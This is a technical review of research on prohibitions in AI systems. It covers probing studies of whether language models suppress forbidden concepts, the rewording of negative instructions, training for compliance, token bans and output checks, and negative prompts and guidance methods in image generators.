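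Ramnauth and Scassellati searched for the forbidden concept inside the model. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that turn an internal vector h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

They fitted the weights w and the constant b using sentences that evoke a concept (for example, a white bear crossing a frozen landscape) and similar sentences that don't (a seal on a frozen shore). A high score means the vector resembles those from sentences about white bears. The probes classified 78% to 83% of held-out examples correctly, depending on which tokens the vectors came from.

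The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B at the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | Concept not mentioned | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forbidden concepts were much easier to recover than concepts the prompt had not mentioned, and usually slightly harder to recover than requested ones. A strong version of the white bear effect would make forbidden concepts the easiest to recover. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that their results did not generally support this prediction.

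The largest exception came from probing only the last token, where forbidden concepts scored 0.67 at layer 3 and requested ones 0.37. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. In the paper's examples, the ban ends with the concept ("Do not mention white bear"), but the request continues with "in the description", which puts its last token further from the concept. Requested concepts even scored slightly lower than unmentioned ones (0.39), which suggests that the probe detected them poorly at that position.

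The high scores for forbidden concepts are also weak evidence about suppression. Forbidden concepts already scored 0.80 at layer 0, the model's input before any layer has processed it, so the probe must have been responding largely to the words in the prompt.

To address this objection, Ramnauth and Scassellati also banned each concept by description, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Llama's score, averaged across its layers, was 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the prompt did not mention the concept and 0.77 when it requested the concept. The scores fell in the same order for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The result therefore does not depend on the concept's name. But anyone who reads the description will probably think of a polar bear, with or without a ban, and the experiment lacked a control prompt that gave the description without the ban.

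The researchers also tested whether forbidden concepts leak into a model's output by scoring how similar each output was in meaning to the concept. When they told a model not to mention self-harm, for instance, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

| Prompt | Average similarity | Outputs analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept not mentioned | 0.275 | 408 |
| Concept forbidden by name | 0.284 | 375 |
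| Concept forbidden by description | 0.282 | 380 |
| Something unrelated forbidden | 0.299 | 408 |
| Concept requested | 0.395 | 408 |

Forbidding a concept increased the text's similarity to it from 0.275 to 0.284, which Ramnauth and Scassellati count as leakage. But forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, increased that similarity more, to 0.299, so the smaller increase can't be evidence that forbidding a concept draws the text towards it.

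The table also doesn't show that the ban pushed the text away from the concept. It omits 33 of the 408 outputs under the direct ban, presumably because they named the concept, and such outputs should be among the most similar to it. If the missing outputs had an average similarity of about 0.47, the average under the direct ban would match the average under the unrelated ban. If they all named the concept, the model broke the direct ban in 8% of cases, only slightly less than the 10% in which it named the concept unprompted.

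### Copying a sentence without thinking about aquariums

A concept is easier to separate from the words of the prompt if the model is writing about something else. In an experiment first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). The copied text was the same in both cases, so any difference had to be internal.

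Lindsey obtained a vector for aquariums by recording a model's internal state after the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average state for other words. Lindsey then measured the vector's cosine similarity with the model's state at each token of the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

All the models represented the word more strongly when Lindsey told them to think about it than when he told them not to. Even when told not to, most represented it somewhat more strongly than unrelated words. Promising the models a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as telling them to. The difference was much smaller or absent between statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions, so the models were not just reacting to a negative word near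 "aquariums".

Lindsey's main comparison is between suppressing a thought and concentrating on it, as in the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues. His other comparison uses words the prompt never mentioned. Neither comparison shows whether "don't think about aquariums" has a different effect from mentioning aquariums in passing.

Several follow-ups added a prompt that did not mention the concept. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* used a second model to turn Gemma's internal states into written descriptions. GPT-4.1 then scored, from 0 to 100, how clearly each description referred to the concept.

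| Instruction | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Concept not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The ban therefore left only faint traces of the concept. In 4 of 2,500 trials, Gemma followed the ban too thoroughly. The sentence it had to copy contained the forbidden word, and Gemma paraphrased instead of copying exactly. When the concept was "bread", for example, it turned the bread baking in an oven into "warm material" in a "heated compartment".

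Other open models gave similar results. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tested 14 models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that "don't think" usually left the concept near the level of unrelated words, though often slightly above it. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with model size. Because even the smallest models had a gap, the study suggests a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks a concept as more or less worth attending to. *Measuring activation control in LLMs* tested 25 models, and in most of them "don't think" left the concept at about the same level as no instruction did.

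Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, because they also tested prompts that mentioned the concept without any instruction about it. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It lists the words an internal state tends to make a model say, immediately or later, averaged over many contexts. They counted a concept as present if it topped this list at any layer and any token of the copied sentence.

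Without an instruction or a mention, the concept almost never appeared. In two of three tasks, mentioning it made it appear in most trials, and "don't think" left the rate roughly the same. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the white bear effect because the concept appeared more often under the ban than with no instruction. But by the standard used for people, the ban is better compared with the mention alone, and that comparison shows neither enhancement nor successful suppression.

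When the prompt instead described the concept as irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared much less often than when the prompt only mentioned it. But *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tested the same wording on open models by measuring concept vectors and found that it gave no more control than "don't think".

The ban looks much more effective in Gemma than in Claude, partly because the studies count differently. Gurnee and colleagues would count a concept that appeared strongly at a single token, whereas averaging over a whole sentence would nearly hide it. In Gemma, the traces that remained under "don't think" were mostly brief spikes of this kind. The models themselves may also differ.

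### Differences between models and people

A person has to remember the instruction about the white bear, but a model normally keeps the words "white bear" in its context, where attention can draw on them at every later token. Finding the concept in the model's internal states may therefore show only that the ban is still in the text. A low score also does not prove that the concept is gone. A reader of *Measuring activation control in LLMs* objected that a model might represent "avoid bread" differently from "bread", so a vector for bread could miss it.

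The same difference complicates any test of rebound. If a user lifts a ban, both the ban and its withdrawal stay in the conversation. If a program deletes them, the only trace left is in the text the model wrote under the ban, so a leftover search for the forbidden word could not cause a rebound. None of these studies lifted a ban and then measured what happened.

Researchers have not found anything in language models like the separate search and monitoring processes in Wegner's theory. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep a concept active to check that it is avoiding that concept. Their probes show that information about the concept is present, but not that the model uses this information for checking.

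Gurnee and colleagues found a possible sign of monitoring. When they told a Claude model not to think about a concept, the Jacobian lens showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the concept. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the same instruction not to think about the concept produced rates of 17% and 30%. The words could be a reaction to failing at the task, but the researchers acknowledge that they might instead be a response to the instruction. The concept surfaced in nearly every trial, which left few successful trials for comparison.

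"Load" is also a loose analogy. Mann and colleagues put their distractors between the ban and the measurement, so the distractors are more like a delay than a second task. Longer text can dilute attention to the ban, but the model still runs all its layers for the next token, so processing text about cows does not reduce the computation available for avoiding "sheep".

*Measuring activation control in LLMs* came closer to imposing a real load. It replaced the copying task with algebra problems that required factoring the derivative of a polynomial. As the problems became harder, the models made more mistakes but continued to represent the concept they had to think about, although the results do not rule out a modest decline in that representation. The results also mainly concern holding on to a thought, whereas Wegner's prediction is about unwanted thoughts. Testing that prediction would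 require comparing "don't think about bread" with a bare mention of bread at each level of difficulty.

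## Rewording instructions, training compliance and checking outputs

When a model keeps producing what a user has forbidden, the user can reword the request, the developer can train the model to comply better, or a program can block unwanted words and reject bad outputs. These remedies address different causes of failure.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | The prompt names the target or offers no alternative to it | The new request may mean something else |
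| Training | The model responds too weakly to prohibitions | Training data, computing time and access to the weights |
| Banning tokens | Sampling can pick any token that has some probability | Poor answers when the banned token was the natural choice |
| Checking and regenerating | Any | Extra outputs, delay and a reliable checker |

### What AI companies recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, advises, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". To avoid markdown, the symbols that mark headings and lists, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". OpenAI similarly advises developers, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". For pictures, Google's *Gemini image generation best practices* says, "Describe what you want, not what you don't".

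All three companies still use prohibitions in their examples. Anthropic's sample prompt against excessive formatting includes "DO NOT" and "NEVER". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a prompt that bans "delve", "foster" and other overused words. Google suggests replacing "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic", which still contains "no", though elsewhere it suggests just "empty street".

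OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* contradicts Google's advice by telling users to state what they don't want, such as logos or watermarks, and to remove an object from a picture by naming it. This may be because the two companies' models differ. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 drew forbidden objects less often than Google's Nano Banana. But none of these guides gives test results for its advice on prohibitions, so they are weak evidence about what works.

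A prohibition's position in the prompt may also matter. In its guide for Gemini 3, the predecessor of Gemini 4, Google warns that the model may drop prohibitions that come early in a complex prompt, and recommends putting them at the end. The warning also covers word counts and formatting rules, so the problem isn't limited to prohibitions.

### How rewording can change the request

A user who wants an article about France that doesn't mention Paris could ask for an article about rural France, forbid mention of "the capital" without naming it, or ask for examples from Lyon.

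Asking only for what is wanted keeps the target's name out of the prompt. This helps when the name itself causes the failure, as it did in the open image generators that Huang and colleagues tested. In a language model, however, a ban usually makes the target less likely, even though it names it. If a prompt asks for an article about rural France instead of banning Paris, the article could easily mention the train from Paris, because nothing in the prompt discourages it.

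Rewording a ban as a positive description also changes the request, because the description has to pick something from everything the ban permits. "Describe France without mentioning any cities" permits an article about French law, cheese or rivers. "Describe the French countryside" rules out most of these, and "describe France" allows cities again. Google's "empty, deserted street" excludes pedestrians, whom "no cars" would have allowed. Rewording is exact only when there is a single alternative, as when "a lamp that is not on" becomes "a lamp that is off".

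Naming a category instead of a specific word keeps that word out of the prompt, but makes the ban wider and its limits less clear. According to Google, a general instruction such as "do not infer" can make Gemini 3 fail at basic arithmetic, because the model applies it too broadly. Google recommends telling the model to calculate and reason from the given text, and banning only outside information. A description can still point to the target. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes detected forbidden concepts that the prompt described but did not name.

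A prompt can keep the prohibition and add a substitute for the model to produce instead. In OpenAI's improved example, a support chatbot still must not ask for a username or password, but it now refers the customer to a help article. A substitute could help when the model has no acceptable alternative to the target, as with some of Rana's prompts.

### Controlled tests of rewording

The WISE test showed that switching from one positive sentence to another can reduce compliance as much as switching to a negative one. A company that compares only one "do" instruction with one "do not" instruction could therefore easily mistake the effect of a particular wording for the effect of negation.

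*Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2024) tested whether positive paraphrases help a model understand negation. Rezaei and Blanco trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negations. Its accuracy was 64.9% with the passage alone and 67.1% when they added a paraphrase of the negated sentence that was generated to avoid negation. Part of that small gain may come from the extra text, since repeating the negated sentence gave 65.2% and adding an ordinary paraphrase gave 65.7%.

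The paraphrases that helped most were often inaccurate. In a sample of 100, only 64% preserved the original meaning, compared with 90% of the ordinary paraphrases. One changed "unpopular central government" to "central government". Another 23% of the sample still contained a negation, and a person could remove it from only 15 of those 23, so some negations apparently have no natural positive version.

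Rezaei and Blanco measured understanding rather than obedience and kept the original sentence next to the paraphrase. Their results therefore give some support to adding a positive version to a prohibition, as OpenAI's "just" implies, but not to replacing the prohibition.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) suggests that a model's habits affect its compliance with programming rules more than the form of the rules does. Tang had models write 247 programs under six rules each, two of which went against what Tang expected models to do by default. The models followed 90.5% of these rules and 99.8% of the others. Tang wrote the rules as full sentences, short phrases or compact tags, such as "NO TW" for a ban on the styling tool Tailwind, and compliance was between 96% and 97% in every format.

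Two rules about web page styling accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. One required CSS Modules, which keep the styling in a separate file, and models failed to use them in 17 of 21 programs. The other prohibited writing the styling directly into the code, and models broke it in 19 of 21. The first rule also conflicted with a requirement for a single output file, which may be responsible for some of its failures.

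Tang suspects that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but the study doesn't test this, because the rules that went against the model's habits include both kinds of wording. Tang's results fit Rana's finding that a ban fails more often when the model would probably have produced the banned output anyway. If habit is the main cause, positive wording won't help much, because the model still has to do something it rarely does.

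A prohibition that goes against a model's habits doesn't always fail either. In a follow-up, Tang gave one model eight prohibitions on common programming tools and had it write nine programs under each. The model obeyed seven of them every time but broke the eighth, a ban on Python's urllib library, in all nine programs.

### Training on a bad answer and its revision

Training can address the weak response itself. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, taught chatbots to avoid whatever topic the prompt forbids, so that a developer wouldn't have to train a new model for each ban. They built their training data in several steps:

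1. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas, which the researchers checked by hand. One of each pair became the forbidden topic and the other its substitute.
2. Another model planned and wrote a conversation that began with the substitute and ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden topic.
3. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply, then rewrote it to leave out the forbidden topic and return to the substitute.
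4. A program discarded conversations in which the original reply didn't mention the forbidden topic or the revised one still did.

The original and revised replies form a preference pair. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better reply in each pair. In that method, the loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β · (r_revised − r_original))

where r is the logarithm of how many times likelier the reply has become since training began, and β was 0.5. At the start, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the revised reply becomes 7.4 times likelier and the original 7.4 times less likely, the difference in r is 4 and the loss falls to 0.13.

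During training and testing, the prompt forbade one topic and told the chatbot to discuss the substitute. The test used pairs that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic, with uncertainties of about one point.

| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
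| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Training roughly halved the rate under a ban but did not change the rate without one, so the models had learned to respond to the prohibition rather than to avoid the topics altogether. Their scores on general tests changed little.

Castricato and colleagues write that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt bans it. In their own results, mentions rose in only one of the four untrained models, and only slightly. The ban reduced mentions too little in OpenHermes-13B and worked fairly well on the other two.

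The prompt always supplied a substitute, so the test can't show how well the trained models would obey a bare "do not mention Adidas". Another limit is that the test conversations came from the same process as the training data. Castricato and colleagues left bans on whole categories, or on two topics at once, for future work.

These models are several generations old. Some newer ones did well at Taboo and in the tests by McCauley and colleagues, but those tasks differ from the one Castricato and colleagues used. The results also don't show how much of that success comes from training on prohibitions rather than from better training in general.

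### Banning tokens during sampling

An instruction only shifts a token's probability, but the program that samples from the model can set it to zero. Before each choice, the program replaces the banned token's logit with minus infinity, and softmax then divides the probability among the other tokens:

new probability of v = p(v) / (1 − p(banned token))

Suppose the model answers the question about France with "Paris" 90% of the time, "The" 6% and "Lyon" 4%. Banning "Paris" raises "The" to 60% and "Lyon" to 40%. "The" could begin a correct answer, such as "The city on the Seine", but "Lyon" is wrong and is now ten times as likely. A token ban keeps the token from appearing, but it doesn't help the model find a good alternative.

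A ban can also miss the forbidden word. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space in front, and the capitalized "PARIS" may consist of other tokens. The model might also build the word from the pieces "Par" and "is". Banning "is" everywhere would disrupt ordinary English, so a program can ban it only after "Par". The model must then continue "Par" some other way, and may write "Parma". It can still write "Parisian", if that has its own token, or a synonym such as "the City of Light". The ban also blocks harmless uses such as "plaster of Paris".

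Token bans take almost no compute, but they require control over sampling, which users of a company's model may not have. OpenAI, for example, tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they use GPT-6 with reasoning switched on.

### Checking the output and trying again

A program can instead wait for the complete output, check it for the target and request a new one if the target appears. Sometimes it can delete the unwanted part. Anthropic recommends this for leftover introductory phrases such as "Here is the summary". Deleting "Paris" from an answer, however, may leave a broken sentence.

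If each attempt fails with probability f, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is fᵏ, and the average number needed for one success is 1/(1 − f). At the 44% failure rate that Rana found for nearly certain words, three attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. Image generators can need many more attempts. If 87% of pictures show the forbidden object, as human judges found for two open generators, a user would need about eight pictures on average to get one without it.

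These estimates are too optimistic because failures cluster on particular prompts. A 44% average could come from some prompts that nearly always fail and others that nearly always succeed, and retrying does little for the first group. With greedy decoding, a retry usually produces the same answer, so the program has to change the prompt or ask for a revision.

A revision can also fail. When Castricato and colleagues left the conversation plan in the prompt, the model tended to keep the forbidden topic in its rewritten reply, so they removed the plan before the rewrite.

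All of this depends on the checker. A search for exact words misses synonyms, and a search for "Adidas" would also reject a polite refusal to discuss Adidas. A looser check raises false alarms. Castricato and colleagues combined measures of spelling with a comparison of vectors that represent meaning, and chose the cutoff by looking at the quality of the results.

Tang's program for checking code originally flagged 73 violations, of which 26 were false alarms. In some cases, a forbidden keyword appeared only in a comment, which has no effect on what the code does. In the urllib failures, the model had avoided using urllib to connect to the internet but had used urllib.parse, the part of the library that splits up web addresses. Whether that is a violation depends on what the developer wanted to prevent, which a program can't determine from the code.

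Using another model as the checker could help with such cases. Tang reports that models checking the code were too lenient, judging that it satisfied 96.3% of the rules when the program's figure was 95.0%. But the 95.0% figure seems to date from before the false alarms were corrected, after which the program's figure was 96.8%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models were lenient.

### Substitutes for models and for people

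Giving a model a substitute resembles thought substitution in people, such as thinking of a red Volkswagen instead of a white bear. In both cases, the instruction supplies an alternative that the person or model would otherwise have to find.

However, thinking of the Volkswagen mainly reduced thoughts of the bear after people had stopped suppressing them, whereas Castricato and colleagues measured mentions while the ban was in force. Thought substitution can also make people forget, but putting a substitute in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken what the model has learned about Paris.

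Removing the target's name from a prompt is closer to the Think/No-Think procedure, which doesn't name the target, than to anything in the white bear experiments, where participants always know about the bear. Think/No-Think participants still know which word to avoid, however.

Token bans and output checks resemble thought suppression only in how they are described. A token ban acts after the model has computed a high score for "Paris", and an output check acts after the model has written it, so both are more like an editor crossing out the word.

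## Negative prompts and classifier-free guidance

A user can type "lamp" in the separate negative prompt field instead of adding "without a lamp" to the description. The text encoder then encodes "lamp" like any other word, and the sampling program does the subtracting, so the generator doesn't have to process a negation. The program subtracts through classifier-free guidance, a method that developers originally added to make pictures follow the prompt more closely.

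### How guidance works

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method. During training, the developer randomly blanks out some captions, so that one network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. In the paper's tests, which used category labels instead of captions, blanking out 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse.

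To generate a picture, the network runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The program then combines the two predictions:

result = reference + s × (prompt prediction − reference)

The reference is the prediction for the empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the reference cancels out and the result is the prediction for the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

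The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let x be a picture and c the prompt. The aim is to favor pictures that are plausible and also easy to recognize as c, so each picture gets a weight of p(x) · p(c|x)^s. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) equals p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient ∇, which is the direction in which the weight rises fastest as the picture changes, removes p(c):

∇ log weight = ∇ log p(x) + s × (∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x))

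At any one step, the network's noise prediction is roughly one of these gradients times a fixed negative number. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the guidance formula. However, Ho and Salimans note that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any actual classifier. In their tests, stronger guidance made individual pictures clearer but the set less varied, and it tended to saturate the colors.

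According to *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025), users discovered that they could replace the empty prompt with a description of something unwanted. The formula then pushes the picture away from that description.

### A desk and a lamp in numbers

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first measures how strongly a prediction moves the picture towards a desk, and the second how strongly towards a lamp. The prompt "a desk" gives (1.0, 0.3), where the second number is above zero because desks in photographs often have lamps. The table uses invented predictions and s = 3.

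| Main prompt | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a desk" (1.0, 0.3) | empty (0, 0) | (3.0, 0.9) |
| "a desk" (1.0, 0.3) | "lamp" (0.1, 1.0) | (2.8, −1.1) |
| "a desk without a lamp" (1.0, 0.6) | empty (0, 0) | (3.0, 1.8) |
| "a desk" (1.0, 0.3) | "no lamp", understood correctly (0.1, −0.3) | (2.8, 1.5) |

In the first row, guidance triples the figures for both the lamp and the desk, though the user never mentioned a lamp. In the second, the negative prompt changes the lamp figure to 1.0 + 3 × (0.3 − 1.0) = −1.1 and hardly affects the desk figure.

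The third row shows how banning an object in the main prompt can make it more likely to appear. If the word "lamp" raises the lamp figure from 0.3 to 0.6, guidance also triples that increase. Guidance doesn't cause the error, since it would also magnify a correct response to "without". But in the open generators Huang and colleagues tested, naming an object to forbid it usually made it more likely. Adding the negative prompt "lamp" to the third row gives −0.2, which is still worse than leaving the lamp out of the main prompt.

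The last row shows why the negative field should contain "lamp" and not "no lamp". If the generator ignores "no", the word has no effect. If it interprets "no" correctly, the program pushes the picture away from a scene without a lamp, and so towards one with a lamp. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a 19th-century gentleman without a mustache. According to the paper, Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw the mustache, and the negative prompt should be "A mustache".

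The formula also shows that a negative prompt will fail if the main prompt evokes the target just as strongly. If both are at 1.0, the result is 1.0 at any guidance scale. This may happen when the main prompt is "bicycle" and the negative prompt is "wheels". Guo and Du used ChatGPT to generate 200 such pairs of prompts, in which the unwanted thing is usually an essential part of the wanted one. Qwen-Image left the part out only 19% of the time when it was in the negative prompt, and only 10% when the main prompt ruled it out with "no". Without a run that used neither method, it is unclear how much either one helped.

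### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked attention in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 sampling steps. In a picture of a woman, attention linked to the word "glasses" settled on her head within four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but took until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. Across ten pairs of prompts, the strength of attention linked to unwanted objects, relative to attention linked to the main prompt, peaked around step 5. For unwanted qualities such as "ugly", it leveled off around step 10.

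The delay occurs because the two predictions don't exchange information within a step. Both start from the same half-formed picture, so the negative prompt can't locate the glasses until the main prompt has produced a face. Once it locates them, the two predictions cancel in that area. In one example, the negative prompt removed a potted plant when attention reached it between steps 4 and 7. In another, attention arrived at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only small details changed.

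A negative prompt can also cause the object it names to appear. In some examples, the generator drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but did draw them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first few steps only. According to Ban and colleagues, subtracting the outline of a pair of glasses from a plain background leaves an outline, just as adding one would, and the network then treats it as the start of real glasses. The negative prompt keeps blocking the glasses while it stays on, but they develop if the program withdraws it.

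Their evidence for the first part of this explanation is fairly direct, since the negative prompt shifted the main prediction towards the unwanted object in five pairs of prompts. For the second part, they report that each noise prediction was up to 99.5% similar to the one before. This doesn't show that the push towards the glasses persists, because the picture barely changes in one step and consecutive predictions would be similar anyway.

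This sequence has the same form as rebound in people. But the withdrawn negative prompt leaves a trace only in the unfinished picture, so we don't need anything like a continuing search for the target to explain the sequence. Ban and colleagues also show selected pictures and don't report how often this happens.

They recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. To test this, they generated pictures from captions, had GPT-4V list the objects in them, and generated the pictures again with one of those objects as the negative prompt. According to GPT-4V, the object disappeared in 63.5% of cases when the negative prompt was used at every step and in 54.2% when it was used only for the middle steps. (A caption in the paper swaps these two figures, but the ratio it reports, 85%, fits only the order given here.) Human judges gave higher figures, 80.4% and 65.1%.

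The shorter use preserved more of the original picture. GPT-4V judged its output closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, and people in 88%. The removal rates are far above the 19% for Qwen-Image, probably because many of the objects were incidental to the scene rather than essential parts of something the user requested.

### Side effects of a constant push

In the desk example, the lamp figure ended at −1.1, although 0 would have been enough. *ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) attributes this overshoot to the way ordinary negative guidance divides a picture's weight by the probability that it shows the target. Suppose one picture has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a lamp and another a one-in-a-million chance. Neither really has a lamp, but the second gets a thousand times the weight. Sampling therefore drifts towards strange pictures that are as unlike a lamp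 as possible.

Negative guidance of constant strength can also damage wanted content that resembles the target. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the negative prompt "strawberries" removed every red fruit. In other examples, negative prompts weakened a tree and a traveler that the main prompt had requested.

A negative prompt also pushes on the image when its target was never going to appear. Koulischer and colleagues generated an image of an English breakfast with the negative prompt "The view of a skyline". The result still looked like a breakfast, but the negative prompt had needlessly changed details such as a teacup.

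### Guidance that adapts to the picture

Koulischer and colleagues' answer is to make the push depend on p, the estimated probability that the unfinished picture is heading towards the target. They give each picture a weight of p(x) · (1 − p), which favors plausible pictures without the target but doesn't reward extreme distance from it. Taking the gradient, as before, gives this strength for the push:

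strength = λ₀ × p / (1 − p)

Here λ₀ is a constant that the user sets. When p is 0.01, the strength is about 0.01 × λ₀, so the push nearly vanishes. The strength equals λ₀ when p is 0.5 and nine times λ₀ when p is 0.9. To estimate p, the program compares each new version of the picture with two predictions, one for the target and one for pictures in general. If the new version is closer to the target prediction, p rises.

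In tests on small pictures from ten categories, this method excluded a category with less harm to the others than a constant push. There is much less evidence for text prompts. Koulischer and colleagues used only five, and they measured how much the pictures changed, not whether the target was gone. As intended, an unrelated negative prompt changed the picture less with this method than with a constant push.

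The method depends heavily on the estimate of p. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that the strength is extremely sensitive to p when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the strength, from 49 to 99 times λ₀.

Chang and colleagues avoid estimating this probability. They measure the distance d between the prediction for the negative prompt and the prediction for the empty prompt, and multiply the push by

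2e^(−τd²) / (1 + e^(−τd²))

where τ controls how quickly the push fades. If the two predictions agree, the multiplier is 1. If τd² is 4, it is about 0.04. A large distance means that the current picture has little to do with the target, so the program mostly leaves it alone.

The test used 100 pairs of similar categories, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies, with one as the prompt and the other as the negative prompt. It also included two older methods. Safe Latent Diffusion varies the push across the picture, and Perp-Neg drops the part of the push that directly opposes the main prompt.

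| Method | Wanted category shown | Unwanted category avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 49.6% | 99.96% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77.9% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic (Koulischer and colleagues) | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Perp-Neg | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| Contrastive (Chang and colleagues) | 91.0% | 99.3% |

The constant push almost always prevented a husky, but about half the time it didn't produce a malamute either. It would have ranked first in a study that measured only removal.

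With ordinary text prompts, the differences were much smaller. Chang and colleagues used prompts that overlapped with the negative prompt without contradicting it, and had a model judge whether each picture satisfied both. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the constant push succeeded in 73.0% of cases and the contrastive method in 77.8%. On the larger SDXL, the figures were 79.3% and 81.2%, and Safe Latent Diffusion reached 81.3%. Adaptive guidance therefore seems most useful when the wanted and unwanted things look alike.

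*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) adds negative prompts as the picture develops, to steer it away from conventional examples of a category. Because the goal is an unusual picture, side effects that change it in unexpected ways can be useful.

### Models that generate in a few steps

Some developers speed up a generator by training a copy of it to produce a picture in one to eight steps. This process, called distillation, usually makes the negative prompt useless because developers normally run the copy with guidance off. This is equivalent to setting s = 1, where the reference has no effect.

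Turning guidance back on doesn't solve the problem. Guo and Du tried a scale of 2.8 in a four-step model, with "lake" as the negative prompt for a winter landscape. The lake remained and the trees became garishly saturated. With so few steps, the two predictions have little chance to converge on the same object and cancel. The output can look like a blend of both prompts.

A related kind of distillation trains the network to output the guided prediction in a single pass. The network learns the effect of subtracting the empty-prompt prediction and no longer computes that prediction separately, so a negative prompt cannot take the empty prompt's place.

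Several replacements work inside the attention layers, where the text influences the picture. NASA computes attention separately for the main and negative prompts, then subtracts a fixed fraction of the negative prompt's output from the main prompt's. Normalized attention guidance (NAG) exaggerates the difference between the two outputs, much as classifier-free guidance does, and then limits the size of the result to protect image quality.

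Guo and Du's value sign flip puts both prompts into the same attention calculation. Each word has a key, which determines how much attention a patch of the picture gives it, and a value, which is what the word contributes. They leave the keys alone but multiply the values of the negative prompt by −α. Suppose α is 3.3 and a patch of bare wall gives 80% of its attention to "desk" and 20% to "lamp". It receives

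0.8 × desk value − 0.66 × lamp value

A patch where a lamp is forming might give "lamp" 70% of its attention, and it would receive

0.3 × desk value − 2.31 × lamp value

The push is therefore strongest where the lamp is starting to appear, and the method needs no separate estimate of the lamp's probability. When Guo and Du flipped the whole representation of the word, including the key, the method had almost no effect. They suggest the method then pushed on the parts of the picture least like the target.

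The table shows results on their 200 prompt pairs, with two images per pair. A vision-language model checked whether the unwanted part was gone and the main object was present, and rated quality from 0 to 1. All rows except the last use a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Method | Unwanted part gone | Main object present | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
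| NAG, original settings | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| NAG, settings for stronger removal | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| Value sign flip, settings for quality | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value sign flip, settings for removal | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100.0% | 0.956 |

The first row gives the baseline without a negative prompt. About a fifth of those pictures already lacked the part, because the main prompts sometimes hinted that it was missing, for example with the word "empty". At its quality settings, value sign flip roughly doubled that rate without visible harm to the pictures. At its stronger settings, it left out the main object in 13% of pictures.

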